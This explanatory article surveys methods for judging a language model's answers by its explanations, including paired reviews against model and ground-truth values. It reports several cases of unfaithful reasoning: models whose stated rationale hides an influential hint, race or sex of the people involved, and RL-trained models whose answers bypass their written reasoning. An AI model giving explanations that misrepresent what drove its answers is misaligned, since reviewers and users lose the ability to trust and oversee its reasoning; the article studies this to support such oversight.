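# Judging a Language Model's Answers by the Explanations It Gives for Them

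## Answers, explanations and what a reviewer can ask of them

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. People also use language models to make judgements, such as flagging a likely illness, grading an essay, or checking a claim against the evidence, and they often ask for reasons. A reviewer can then check whether the reasons support the model's answer and, if someone knows the right answer, whether they support that too.

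For *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected answers and explanations from 18 language models, mostly about short profiles of people. One profile described a married woman aged 31 to 40 with a bachelor's degree and an entry-level sales job. She earned under $3,000 a month, had been with the company for two years at most, worked no overtime and lived close to work. Asked whether she was likely to leave soon, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered yes and named her short time at the company as the strongest risk. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also answered yes, but gave most weight to the low pay and junior post for someone of her age and education.

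### What counts as an answer

The "yes" in this case is the *output value*, which is the model's final answer. An output value may be a label, a number, a score such as an essay mark, or a verdict. The verdict can be a moral one. In the same experiments, the models had to choose whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. "Value" here does not refer to a model's character or principles.

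A response that weighs both sides without choosing one has no output value, so Mayne and colleagues required every model to pick exactly one option. This requirement can make a model give an answer it has no reason to prefer. In one car dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 objected that it was a false choice, then picked an option arbitrarily "to comply with the required format".

The *ground-truth value* is the answer that people trust to be right, based on expert judgement, measurement or proof. For the sales employee, it is whether she left. Six of the seven datasets in the study had ground-truth values. The car dilemmas had none, so for those a reviewer can compare the explanation only with the model's verdict.

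When a model's careful explanation conflicts with the ground truth, the ground truth may be wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard test questions, and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. A question about metal fatigue had a different fault. Its official answer assumed a limit of ten million load cycles, although one million is an equally standard choice, so a model could reason correctly and still be marked wrong.

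### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

A language model produces its answer and its explanation by the same process. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The process does not mark some tokens as the decision and others as a report on it.

The order of the answer and explanation matters because a token can influence only what comes after it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the two orders as conditional probabilities. Let *x* be the question, *y* the answer and *z* the explanation. If the answer comes first, the model draws *y* from p(*y* | *x*) and then *z* from p(*z* | *x*, *y*), so the explanation may describe what led to the answer but cannot have contributed to it. If the explanation comes first, the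 model draws *z* from p(*z* | *x*) and then *y* from p(*y* | *x*, *z*), so the explanation can contribute to the answer but doesn't necessarily do so. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, point out that a model can hardly write reasons for a label without first implicitly choosing that label.

Two early experiments show that results can depend on whether a model explains before or after it answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested a Google model on school-level arithmetic word problems. The model solved more of them when it reasoned step by step before answering, but reasoning after the answer gave about the same result as no reasoning. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) trained small networks to decide whether one sentence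 implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Networks that gave the label first got 84% of labels right, against just under 82% for networks that explained first. However, the researchers graded only 35% of explanations as correct when the label came first (counting only cases with a correct label), compared with 50% or 64%, depending on the design, when the explanation came first. Part of that gap arose because Camburu and colleagues tuned the label-first network for its labels and the others for their explanations.

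Many current models first write a long stretch of step-by-step text, known as *written reasoning* or chain of thought, and then give the user an answer with a shorter explanation.

### Four questions about an explanation

**Does it support the value?** An explanation supports a value if accepting the explanation would give a reader reason to believe that value rather than its alternatives. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers roughly this question. Five workers saw each input with the model's label and explanation and said whether the explanation supported the label, and the majority answer was used.

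The reviewer also needs to see the question, because the same explanation can support opposite judgments. "A woman is a person" is a good reason to conclude that a person is in the park from the statement "A woman is in the park". Camburu and colleagues note that it is an equally good reason to reject "There is no person in the park". Wiegreffe and colleagues found that, on one set of commonsense questions, a model choosing among the answers from a human-written explanation alone was right 69% of the time, while a model that also had the question was right 81% of the time.

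An explanation can fail to support an answer even when the answer is right. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives the example of a model that sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and on the next line states x = 73, which is correct but doesn't follow from the working.

**Is it sound?** An explanation is sound if its facts are true and its steps valid. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The prompt contains a false hint, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", which the model copies into its working. The explanation supports the answer, since anyone who accepted that line would have to accept 32 cm as the perimeter, but it is unsound because the sum is 30 cm.

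An explanation can also be true without supporting the answer. Suppose a model predicted that the sales employee would leave and explained that she is married, works no overtime and has a short commute. These facts are all true of her, but they point towards her staying. A correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. Of the 154 physics solutions with correct answers that Yeadon and colleagues studied, 24 contained a false step.

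**Is it faithful?** A faithful explanation reports what led the model to its answer. The triangle explanation also fails this test, because the 32 came from the hint, which the working does not mention. If the model had written that it took the 32 from the hint, the explanation would have been faithful but still unsound.

In one of the car dilemmas, two models gave a respectable argument that appears to be unfaithful. The car could drive on into a barrier, killing the four men inside it, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to drive on, and both explained that a car should not actively turn towards people. When Mayne and colleagues swapped only the sexes, both models chose to swerve. The researchers took only one answer per scenario, so the reversal may be due to chance rather than the sex of the victims, but in either case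 a rule against swerving would have given the same answer both times.

Writers use "faithful" in different senses. Barez and colleagues count an explanation as faithful only if its reasoning is also correct. An older definition by Camburu, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), covers only how accurately the explanation describes the model's decision process, and Camburu warns against confusing this with a correct argument for the task. Camburu's definition is more useful, because under the other one a model that accurately reported its own bad arithmetic would count as unfaithful.

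Researchers also dispute whether an explanation that leaves out an influential hint is unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that it may be incomplete instead, since any short text must compress a large computation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, had already proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation is an approximation and a determined critic can always find a case where it departs from what the model did.

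**Is it plausible?** Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it so that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model is right or the explanation is faithful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Its long, well-informed explanation gave figures for median household income and the gender pay gap and treated her occupation as decisive, but it didn't mention her race or marital status. When Mayne and colleagues changed those two details to Black and divorced, the prediction flipped. Conversely, a correct proof can look like nonsense to someone who cannot follow it.

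Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with persuasive reasons, and assumes the model used those reasons.

A reviewer can determine whether an explanation supports the value by reading both alongside the question. Judging whether the explanation is sound also requires knowledge of the subject. A reviewer cannot determine whether it is faithful by reading it, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, people who understood the model well enough to judge that would not need the explanation. A reader's general impression reflects how plausible the explanation is. Tests of faithfulness therefore change the model's input or its written reasoning and check what happens to the answer.

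### Where the practice came from

Researchers first collected human explanations to train and test models. Some early datasets only marked the words in a text that justified its label. Later ones included free-text explanations. One of these has about 101,000 algebra word problems with worked solutions, and *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) lists it among the 65 explanation datasets in its review. For e-SNLI, a large dataset from 2018, over 6,000 crowd workers explained the labels of some 570,000 sentence pairs. One pair, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", was labelled a contradiction, and a worker explained that holding a stick implies using one's hands. The workers saw the correct label before they wrote, so they were giving reasons for an answer they already had. Their explanations fitted the labels so closely that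 a network given only the explanation recovered the label about 97% of the time.

*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) did the same for commonsense questions, with uneven results. Narang and colleagues found an entry where the question asked what one fills with ink, the answer was "printer", and the recorded explanation was "health complications". They then trained a single model to write the label and explanation in one string, such as "negative explanation: the acting was terrible" for a film review, and warned that it might make up reasons that sounded sensible.

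In 2022, step-by-step prompting reversed the usual order by putting the reasoning before the answer. Wei and colleagues put eight worked examples in this order in the prompt, and large models imitated the pattern. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts that the instruction "Let's think step by step" was soon enough without examples. Wei and colleagues also read 50 chains of reasoning that had ended in a correct answer and found the reasoning correct in 48; the other two had reached the answer by coincidence. They described the written steps as a window into the model's behaviour, but left open what computation lay behind an answer.

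### Three views of what an explanation is worth

Researchers disagree about what a reader can conclude from a model's explanation of its answer. Some treat the explanation as an argument to be judged separately from the answer, because right answers often rest on bad reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human checkers found sound reasoning behind only about half of the correct answers to 146 competition mathematics problems. Mayne and colleagues treat the explanation as evidence about the model and judge it by how well it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. Barez and colleagues hold that written reasoning can be useful for communication but does not by itself show how the model reached its answer. To learn that, they argue, a reader must check the reasoning against the model's internal workings.

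## Two paired reviews and how to read their results together

A reader needs to know which answer an explanation supports before deciding how much it counts as evidence. In a *paired review*, a reviewer reads the explanation beside a single value and judges whether it supports that value. Two paired reviews, one with the model's output value and one with the ground-truth value, show whether the explanation supports the model's answer, the right answer, both or neither.

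Suppose a clinic asks a model how many patients a nurse saw. The nurse had appointments with 3 patients an hour for 6 hours, and 2 of the patients did not come. The right answer is 16, because 3 × 6 = 18 and 18 − 2 = 16.

### The procedure

1. Collect the question, the model's output value and its explanation. Get the ground-truth value from a source other than the model.
2. Delete the stated answer from the explanation, including phrases such as "so the nurse saw 18 patients".
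3. Show one reviewer the question, the trimmed explanation and the output value. Ask whether the explanation, if accepted, gives reason to believe this value rather than another. The reviewer may reply "yes", "no" or "it points to no particular value".
4. Show a different reviewer the same question and explanation with the ground-truth value, and ask the same thing in the same words.
5. Put the two judgments side by side, and note whether the output value equals the ground-truth value.

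The stated answer has to be removed from the explanation because a reviewer could otherwise match "18" there to the 18 on the form without following the reasoning. The last line of a calculation is harder to handle because it is both a step and an answer. In "18 − 2 = 16, so the nurse saw 18 patients", the subtraction should stay when the closing clause is removed, because the review is meant to detect this kind of conflict between the reasoning and the answer.

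Reviewers should not know which value they have. Someone who knows that 16 is the official answer may read the explanation generously, or may judge whether 16 is correct instead of whether the explanation leads to it. A prompt in *Escape the Language Prior* (2026), written for a model judge (a language model that reviews another model's output), avoids the second mistake. The judge must reply "NO" only if the reasoning's conclusion disagrees with the answer or the reasoning breaks off early, whether or not the answer is right. But the prompt labels the value "Final Answer", which reveals its source, and it leaves out the question. A neutral label such as "proposed answer" would work for both reviews.

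The reviews need different reviewers for a similar reason. A person who judges an explanation shown with the answer 18 and then sees it again with 16 can guess that one number is the model's and the other comes from the answer key. The second judgment then becomes a choice between the two numbers. If the judges are models, running each review in a separate conversation prevents this, although two copies of one model may share blind spots.

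A capable reviewer may also solve the problem independently and mentally fill in the steps that a poor explanation leaves out. One partial remedy is to make the reviewer write down where the steps lead before comparing anything. The judge in *AutoRubric* (2025) works this way, and it found replies to math questions about pictures in which the reasoning supported one result but the final answer was different.

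### The five patterns

Let *v* be the output value and *t* the ground-truth value. Let *w* be the *implied value*, the answer a reader would reach from the explanation alone, with the stated answer removed. These three values can match or differ in only five ways.

| Pattern | Explanation, with stated answer removed | *v* | *w* | *t* | Supports *v*? | Supports *t*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
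| All equal | 3 × 6 = 18, and 18 − 2 = 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | yes | yes |
| *v* = *w* only | 3 × 6 = 18 | 18 | 18 | 16 | yes | no |
| *w* = *t* only | 3 × 6 = 18, and 18 − 2 = 16 | 18 | 16 | 16 | no | yes |
| *v* = *t* only | 3 × 6 = 18, and 18 + 2 = 20 | 16 | 20 | 16 | no | no |
| All different | 3 × 6 = 18, and 18 + 2 = 20 | 18 | 20 | 16 | no | no |

The last two rows produce the same pair of judgments, so the reviews alone cannot distinguish them, but comparing *v* with *t* can. If the question has only two possible answers, the three values cannot all differ, so the bottom row cannot occur.

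Some combinations of judgments should never occur, which helps check the reviewers' work. When *v* equals *t*, both reviewers have the same explanation and the same number, so if they disagree, one of them is wrong or the case is borderline. When *v* and *t* differ, two "yes" judgments are also suspect, because the same explanation cannot support both 18 over 16 and 16 over 18.

**If all three values are equal,** the model has offered an argument that leads to the right answer. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model used the argument, since it could have recalled 16 and written a sum to match. It also doesn't show that the steps are valid. If the explanation were "3 × 6 = 19, and 19 − 2 = 16", both equations would be false, but the errors would cancel and all three values would still be 16. Comparing values can't reveal such errors, so someone has to check the steps. Checkers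 of competition mathematics often find invalid steps behind right answers.

***v* = *w* only.** The answer follows from the explanation and both are wrong. Here the model left out the absent patients. This is the most useful kind of error for a human checker, because anyone who spots the omission has a reason to reject the answer. Elbakian and Carton (2025) tested how often wrong answers come with visibly wrong evidence in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro label documents and quote the passages behind each label, then scored the quotes from 0 to 1 on how well they matched passages people had marked. When GPT-4 judged scientific claims against research abstracts, its quotes averaged 0.76 for correct labels and 0.11 for incorrect ones. The gap was statistically clear for GPT-4 on four of the five datasets, all but the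 one covering health claims.

The pattern doesn't prove that the shared mistake caused the answer, and the official answer may be wrong. A reviewer can also miss the mistake if the explanation paraphrases the evidence. Elbakian and Carton made up an example in which a model removes a user's comment because it contains a swear word, "which is a personal attack". That explanation supports removal, but the comment uses the word to praise the barbecue at a new restaurant, which is obvious once the model has to quote the comment. Reviewers therefore need the original input as well as the question.

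**When only *w* = *t* holds**, the explanation is better than the answer. If the reasoning came first, the model probably made a mistake when stating its result. If the answer came first, the model may have guessed 18 and then worked out 16 without correcting its answer.

***v* = *t* only.** The answer is right, but the explanation supports a different one. The model may have reached the answer by a route the explanation doesn't describe, guessed correctly, or corrected a mistake in the answer but not in the explanation.

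**All different.** The explanation and the answer are both wrong, in different ways. In the table, the model's explanation adds the absent patients when it should subtract them, and its final total ignores them. Most likely, neither the explanation nor the answer is much use, but the same pattern would appear if a reviewer misread the explanation.

### Correct steps and a wrong answer

*Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri, 2026) gives the clearest case of *w* = *t* only. Its Novel Operator Test uses nine logical operators, rules that turn two true-or-false inputs into one true-or-false output. "And", for example, gives True only when both inputs are True. Four operators were familiar, and four had invented names, such as TARN and DREM. The ninth, ZENT, was the familiar "exclusive or" (True when exactly one input is True) under an invented name.

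Each problem gave the operator's complete table of results and the input values, and the model had to work out the value of a chain such as ((A ZENT B) ZENT C) ZENT D. A chain's depth is the number of operations in it, so this one has depth 3. Rao and colleagues wrote 50 problems for each operator at each depth from 1 to 10 and gave them to five models, though they tested one of them at only some depths. Invented names make it harder for a model to answer from memory, and a program can check every step.

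At depth 7, Claude Sonnet 4 got 31 of 450 problems wrong. In all 31, its steps were correct and ended in True, but it then gave False as its answer. It never made the opposite error. Eight of the 31 problems used the ordinary "if-then" operator, so unfamiliar names cannot be the whole cause. The same error accounted for 17 of its 19 wrong answers on chains that mixed several operators.

Rao and colleagues then gave each of the 31 pieces of reasoning to Claude and to GPT-4o in new conversations and asked what value the last step had computed (*w* in the terms used above). Claude gave the right value all 31 times and GPT-4o 30 times, so the right answer was clear to a fresh reader.

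They also tried a stricter prompt on a separate sample of 300 depth-7 problems. It made Claude name each step, look up the matching row of the table and write the result before moving on. Errors fell from 34 to none. All 34 failed attempts had already reached True at the last step, so the new prompt probably didn't work by repairing the logic. The new prompt also reserved a line at the end for the final answer, whereas the ordinary prompt asked for only "True" or "False" and Claude wrote out its working anyway. That difference in layout may explain the drop in errors.

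Rao and colleagues attribute this kind of error to the way models generate text one token at a time. As evidence, they report that the error rate stayed at about 6% of problems at three levels of randomness in token selection. However, when they re-ran the 31 failed problems at the least random level, only 46% failed in the same way again, so chance plays some part. Claude also recovered at depth 8, and they only conjecture that longer chains make the model more careful.

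They call the reasoning in these cases faithful. The reasoning is correct, but it concludes True, so it doesn't explain why the model answered False.

### A right answer that the reasoning does not reach

In Rao's cases, a user would do better to trust the working than the answer. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, found the reverse in models that answer questions about images. They trained four small Qwen models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. They rewarded correct final answers and the required layout, but not the quality of the reasoning.

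GPT-5 then judged each reply by extracting the conclusion of the reasoning and the final answer and comparing the two. It marked the pair "Yes" if they meant the same thing, "No" if they differed, and "None" if either was missing. Cao and colleagues counted both "No" and "None" as inconsistent.

On a set of visual puzzles, the replies of one 7-billion-parameter model divided as follows:

- 63% were consistent and right (all equal).
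- 21% were consistent and wrong (*v* = *w* only).
- 13% were inconsistent but right (mostly *v* = *t* only).
- Just under 4% were inconsistent and wrong (*w* = *t* only or all different).

So when this model's final answer differed from the one its reasoning implied, the final answer was right nearly four times in five. Across the whole study, the final answer was also right more often than the implied one in such cases. Cao and colleagues think that rewarding only the answer teaches models shortcuts that bypass the written reasoning. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that models contradicted their own reasoning more often after this type of training.

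A mismatch between *v* and *w* is therefore a warning, but a user can tell which of the two to believe only from *t*.

### Explanations that imply no value

Some explanations don't imply a particular value. "I considered the hourly rate, the length of the shift and the absences" fits 16, 18 or almost any other number. A strict reviewer will reject it beside both values, while a lenient one will accept it beside both because nothing in it conflicts with either. Neither result belongs in the table, so reviewers need a third option.

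Counting such cases as contradictions can distort a result badly. After training, the smallest model that Cao and colleagues tested got 51% of the visual puzzles right, yet its inconsistency rate was 100%. The model probably wrote little or no reasoning for the judge to extract, since it is unlikely to have contradicted itself every time. Cao and colleagues also suggest that small models may produce incomplete or empty reasoning.

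Explanations can also be more or less vague. "Clear argument, some slips in grammar" may support giving an essay 4 or 5 out of 6 and count against giving it 1. The implied value is then a range, and whoever runs the reviews should decide beforehand how wide a range still counts as support.

### Using reasons to find wrong labels

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used something close to the first review to find mistakes made by people. It worked on the same kind of sentence pairs as e-SNLI, labelled as implication, contradiction or neither. Many pairs allow more than one reasonable label, so disagreement between two people doesn't show that either has made an error. To separate mistakes from reasonable disagreement, the researchers had people judge the reasons given for the labels.

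In the first round, four trained annotators labelled 500 pairs. They could give a pair more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in total. At least a month later, the same four people reviewed all the explanations, including their own, without names attached. They answered yes, no or don't know to whether each explanation made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation for it.

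Some errors were slips. One pair of sentences was about Jesuits in Asia who made little effort to convert local people. An annotator chose "implies" and explained that the speaker does not understand, which has nothing to do with either sentence. In the second round, all four annotators rejected it, including the one who wrote it.

In a harder pair, the first statement said that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second said that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator had labeled this a contradiction, with the explanation that the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. On rereading the explanation, that annotator rejected it, presumably because a lowest price doesn't rule out a higher one. Two of the other three annotators accepted it. The label counted as an error under the study's rule, although a majority vote of the other annotators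 would have kept it.

Annotators confirmed 89% of their own explanations, but 188 of the 500 pairs had at least one label that failed the test. Agreement on the labels was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. It rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed the rejected labels, and to 0.69 when they kept only the labels that at least two of the other three annotators accepted.

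According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), one strength of this design is that people wrote their reasons while labelling, so the text records their thinking at the time. This is better than asking people to justify a label that someone else supplied, but a person can still pick a label on instinct and think of the reason a moment later.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to estimate how likely each explanation was to make sense for its label, and ranked the labels from most to least suspect. Of the top 100, 46 were real errors. A ranking based on the other annotators' judgments found 47, and random order found about 15. The best of the other automatic methods, none of which were given the explanations, found about 24, although counting how many of the four annotators had chosen each label found 42. GPT-3.5 was given the same explanations as GPT-4 but found only 21,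 so explanations help only if the judge can assess them.

*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models for both rounds. Four models, two Llama and two Qwen, wrote explanations for each possible label of the same 500 pairs. The prompt let them skip any label they could not reasonably justify, but they hardly ever did. Three of the four explained all three labels for every pair, while the human annotators together had used an average of 1.76 labels per pair. A model can evidently give a reason for almost any answer, so the fact that it gives one is little evidence that the answer is right.

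In the second round, each model scored from 0 to 1 how well an explanation supported its label. A label counted as an error if all its explanations scored below a threshold. Llama-70B's scores averaged 0.85 when it saw its explanations one at a time, but fell to 0.65 when it saw all its explanations for a pair together. The other three models' averages also fell. This makes sense because support depends on the alternatives, which are easier to overlook when only one value is visible. For the same reason, separate reviewers who each see one value may say "yes" too readily. Adding a few explanations paired with deliberately wrong values would show how often they do this.

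The models were weaker than people at finding the errors, and most of their rankings were little better than random. Over the whole ranking, only Llama-70B, when shown all four models' explanations, beat the earlier study's best automatic method that didn't use explanations. It still did much worse than a simple count of annotators' labels. Zuo and colleagues got a better result when they used the scores to clean training data. They trained a small model to predict how 100 crowd workers had split over the labels. With the original human labels, it scored 0.62 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. It scored 0.61 after they removed the errors that people had found in their own work, and up to 0.68 after they removed the errors that the language models had found. The gain is partial, because removing errors usually made the predictions worse on a second measure, which compares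 the full spread of opinion.

In both schemes, the judges saw each explanation only beside the label it was written for, so an explanation that would suit any label could pass. The second paired review guards against this, at least when the output value is wrong, because it puts the same explanation beside a different value.

### When there is no ground-truth value

For a contested moral question there is no *t*, so the second review cannot run in its usual form. The first still can. Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, built a tool for this purpose, in which Claude Opus 4.6 reads a model's reasoning and answer and decides whether the one leads to the other. It doesn't assess whether the answer is correct. It looks for six faults:

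- The reasoning never engages with the question.
- The reasoning argues in incompatible directions.
- The reasoning is too muddled to reach a conclusion.
- The reasoning concludes one thing and the answer is another.
- The answer ignores considerations that the reasoning raised.
- The reasoning is too thin to have produced the answer.

Santano ran the tool on 100 tasks that call for ethical judgment under moral uncertainty. It flagged about 1% of replies from DeepSeek V4 Pro and from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 10% from the open model gpt-oss-120b, mostly for thin reasoning. Rates were higher on multiple-choice questions about the models' own situation, reaching 26% for Gemini on one set. Google releases only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, which may explain some of the thinness.

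The flags need checking. In one task, a geologist wanted to drill faster to collect more water samples, although this would probably kill any organisms near the drill. The gpt-oss model reasoned that its rules forbade a recommendation, noted that it could add a general remark about ethics, decided on "a brief refusal", and refused in one sentence. The tool marked this as inconsistent with high confidence because the general remark was missing, but the reply was the brief refusal the model had decided on. The tool can also miss real contradictions. In a trial on 60 prepared examples, five had reasoning that contradicted itself, and the tool labeled none of them as that type.

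A low flag rate means that the verdicts follow from the reasons given for them. Santano stresses that this is necessary for trusting the reasoning but not sufficient, because a model can reach a verdict first and then write a consistent case for it.

A second review is still possible if the reviewer replaces *t* with a rival verdict. An explanation such as "both choices involve serious harm, and human life must come first" would fit either option in a car dilemma, so it gives no reason to choose. The argument that a car should not actively turn towards people does better because it favours driving on over swerving. But a model may not stick to an argument that passes this test. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 dropped this one when only the sexes of the people involved changed.

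There is some evidence that models often write reasoning that fits either answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning a model wrote when it gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. These pieces of reasoning were 96% as similar to each other as pieces that led to the same answer. Of the models tested, only GPT-4o wrote reliably different reasoning when its answer changed. However, similar wording does not prove that two pieces of reasoning support the same answer, because a single "not" can reverse an argument.

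Another option is to use a human panel's verdict as *t*. The second review then measures whether the model's reasons support the panel's view, which is useful to know but is not a test of moral truth. If the panel is split, the rule from VariErr works better. It can accept several verdicts, as long as at least one person who gave each verdict still accepts their own reason for it when shown that reason a month later without a name attached.

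## The view that an explanation should be judged as an argument

People who hold the argument view think a model's explanation should be judged the way mathematicians judge a proof, without asking how its author thought of it. On this view, the reviewer asks whether the reasons are sound and support the answer, and it doesn't matter whether they describe what happened inside the model.

In the nurse example, "3 × 6 = 18, and 18 − 2 = 16" is a good reason to believe the answer is 16, however the model arrived at it. It would still be a good reason if the model were trying to mislead, because anyone can redo the arithmetic. The main attraction of this view is that a reviewer who can check the reasons doesn't need to trust the model or understand its internal workings, which are hard to understand.

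### Proofs that a computer can check

The extreme case is a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If it accepts the proof, a person only has to check whether the statement in Lean means the same as the original question.

The check does not show how the model found the proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) demonstrates this with a simpler proof language. It cut pieces out of finished proofs and asked models to fill the gaps, giving full credit for any filling as long as the completed proof derived its goal from the premises. In one example, one of the missing steps had been redundant, so the model could fill that gap with any valid step. The checker would accept a correct proof whether the model worked out the missing steps, tried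 thousands of combinations or copied them from somewhere.

A checked proof therefore justifies one result but gives little reason to trust the same model's next answer, which needs its own proof.

Most explanations are in ordinary language, so a person has to check them. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or come close to qualifying. The judges marked 5,062 proofs by language models as correct or incorrect, following written guidelines on which omissions to tolerate. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs independently with probability *p*, two judges agree with probability (1 − *p*)² + *p*², so 90.4% agreement implies an error rate of about 5% per judge. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked a mistake.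 So experts can judge an argument on its merits fairly reliably, at least in competition mathematics.

### How often right answers come with bad reasons

A reviewer who checks only a model's answers can miss unsound reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* tested two open models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, on 146 problems from Chinese competitions, the International Mathematical Olympiad and an online collection. Mathematics graduate students then read the models' working. The models got 117 answers right, but only 58 of those had sound reasoning. On the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, they got 13 answers right, none with sound reasoning.

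The paper's text gives 57.7% as the share of solutions from the online collection that were flawed, but a table gives it as the share of right answers there that had sound reasoning. The table is probably correct, because its rows add up to the overall total of 58.

A solution counted as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the steps before it, so half the solutions could fail even if most individual steps were valid. The solutions averaged about five steps, and if each step independently had an 87% chance of being valid, about half of all five-step solutions would fail.

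The faults were often serious, though. About 60% of the flawed solutions failed mainly through a logical fallacy and 34% through guessing, for example by trying a few cases and assuming that the pattern continues. On the argument view, such guessing is a failure because a few cases don't establish a general claim, although it can be a sensible way to get marks in a test that scores only the final answer.

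Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, reports worse figures for three small models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In one illustration, a model asked for 15% of 80 writes "80 × 0.2 = 12" and answers 12. The answer is right, but the model used 20% instead of 15% and multiplied incorrectly, since 80 × 0.2 is 16.

Advani collected 10,734 pieces of written reasoning on arithmetic problems, science questions, and questions that require facts from several documents. Model judges scored each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. Advani averaged the step scores into a "reasoning integrity score" and called reasoning flawed if it scored below 0.8. Among correct answers, the share with flawed reasoning averaged 50% for Mistral, 55% for Llama and 69% for Qwen. On individual tasks, the share ranged from 44% for Mistral on arithmetic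 to 84% for Qwen on the multi-document questions.

With this cut-off, the result depends on how many steps a model writes. A four-step solution with one wrong step scores 0.75 and fails, but a five-step solution with one wrong step scores exactly 0.8 and passes. A ten-step solution can pass with two wrong steps, even if either one alone would ruin the argument. Advani tried cut-offs from 0.7 to 0.9 but reports the flawed shares only for 0.8, so it isn't clear how much they would change at other cut-offs.

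The paper is also unclear about what the judges did. The main text describes the three-level scoring and names three judge models. The supplement names other models and gives a prompt for a yes-or-no judgment of whether the supplied context fully supports the step. A judge following that prompt would reject a true step that relied on general knowledge, which might help explain the high rates on multi-document questions. The range of 50–69% is best read as a sign that small models often reason badly, rather than as a measurement of how often they do.

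Counting bad steps can also underrate an explanation in which the model corrects its own mistake. *GRACE* (2026) calls a step unfaithful if it departs from the text the model was given, which differs from the meaning of "faithful" used so far. Of the pieces of reasoning with at least one such step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. In some, the model relied on remembered knowledge that happened to match the official answer. In others, the model made a mistake, partly noticed it and changed its conclusion in a later step. A reader can ignore a step the model has withdrawn, so such an explanation may still be a good argument.

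Newer and larger models do better. On problems with a definite answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its accuracy when Dekoninck and colleagues also required a valid proof, while o3 lost almost 30%. The same grading guidelines applied to both, so the gap probably reflects a difference between the models. The 24 physics solutions in which Yeadon and colleagues found a false step behind a right answer made up 16% of the right answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

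That lower rate partly reflects a more lenient standard. Yeadon and colleagues counted false claims as errors but accepted plausible claims without proof, so some of the guesses in *Right Is Not Enough* might have passed. Their standard was strict in another respect, because they counted a false step even if the answer didn't depend on it. The cases were also hard to judge, and the lead author had to settle the label himself in 16 of the 24.

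| Source | Models | What counts as bad reasoning | Share of right answers with bad reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Right Is Not Enough* | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 | Any step that doesn't follow | 50% |
| Advani | Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | Average step score below 0.8 | 50–69%, depending on the model |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | Invalid proof, with some omissions allowed | 8% and almost 30% |
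| Yeadon and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any false claim, with gaps allowed | 16% |

Even expert graders have to decide how flawed a proof can be and still pass. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the graders passed proofs with minor flaws that were probably easy to fix, and some answers were borderline. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) used proofs that people had graded from 0 to 7. Lowering the pass mark from 7 to 6 changed the measured accuracy of most model judges.

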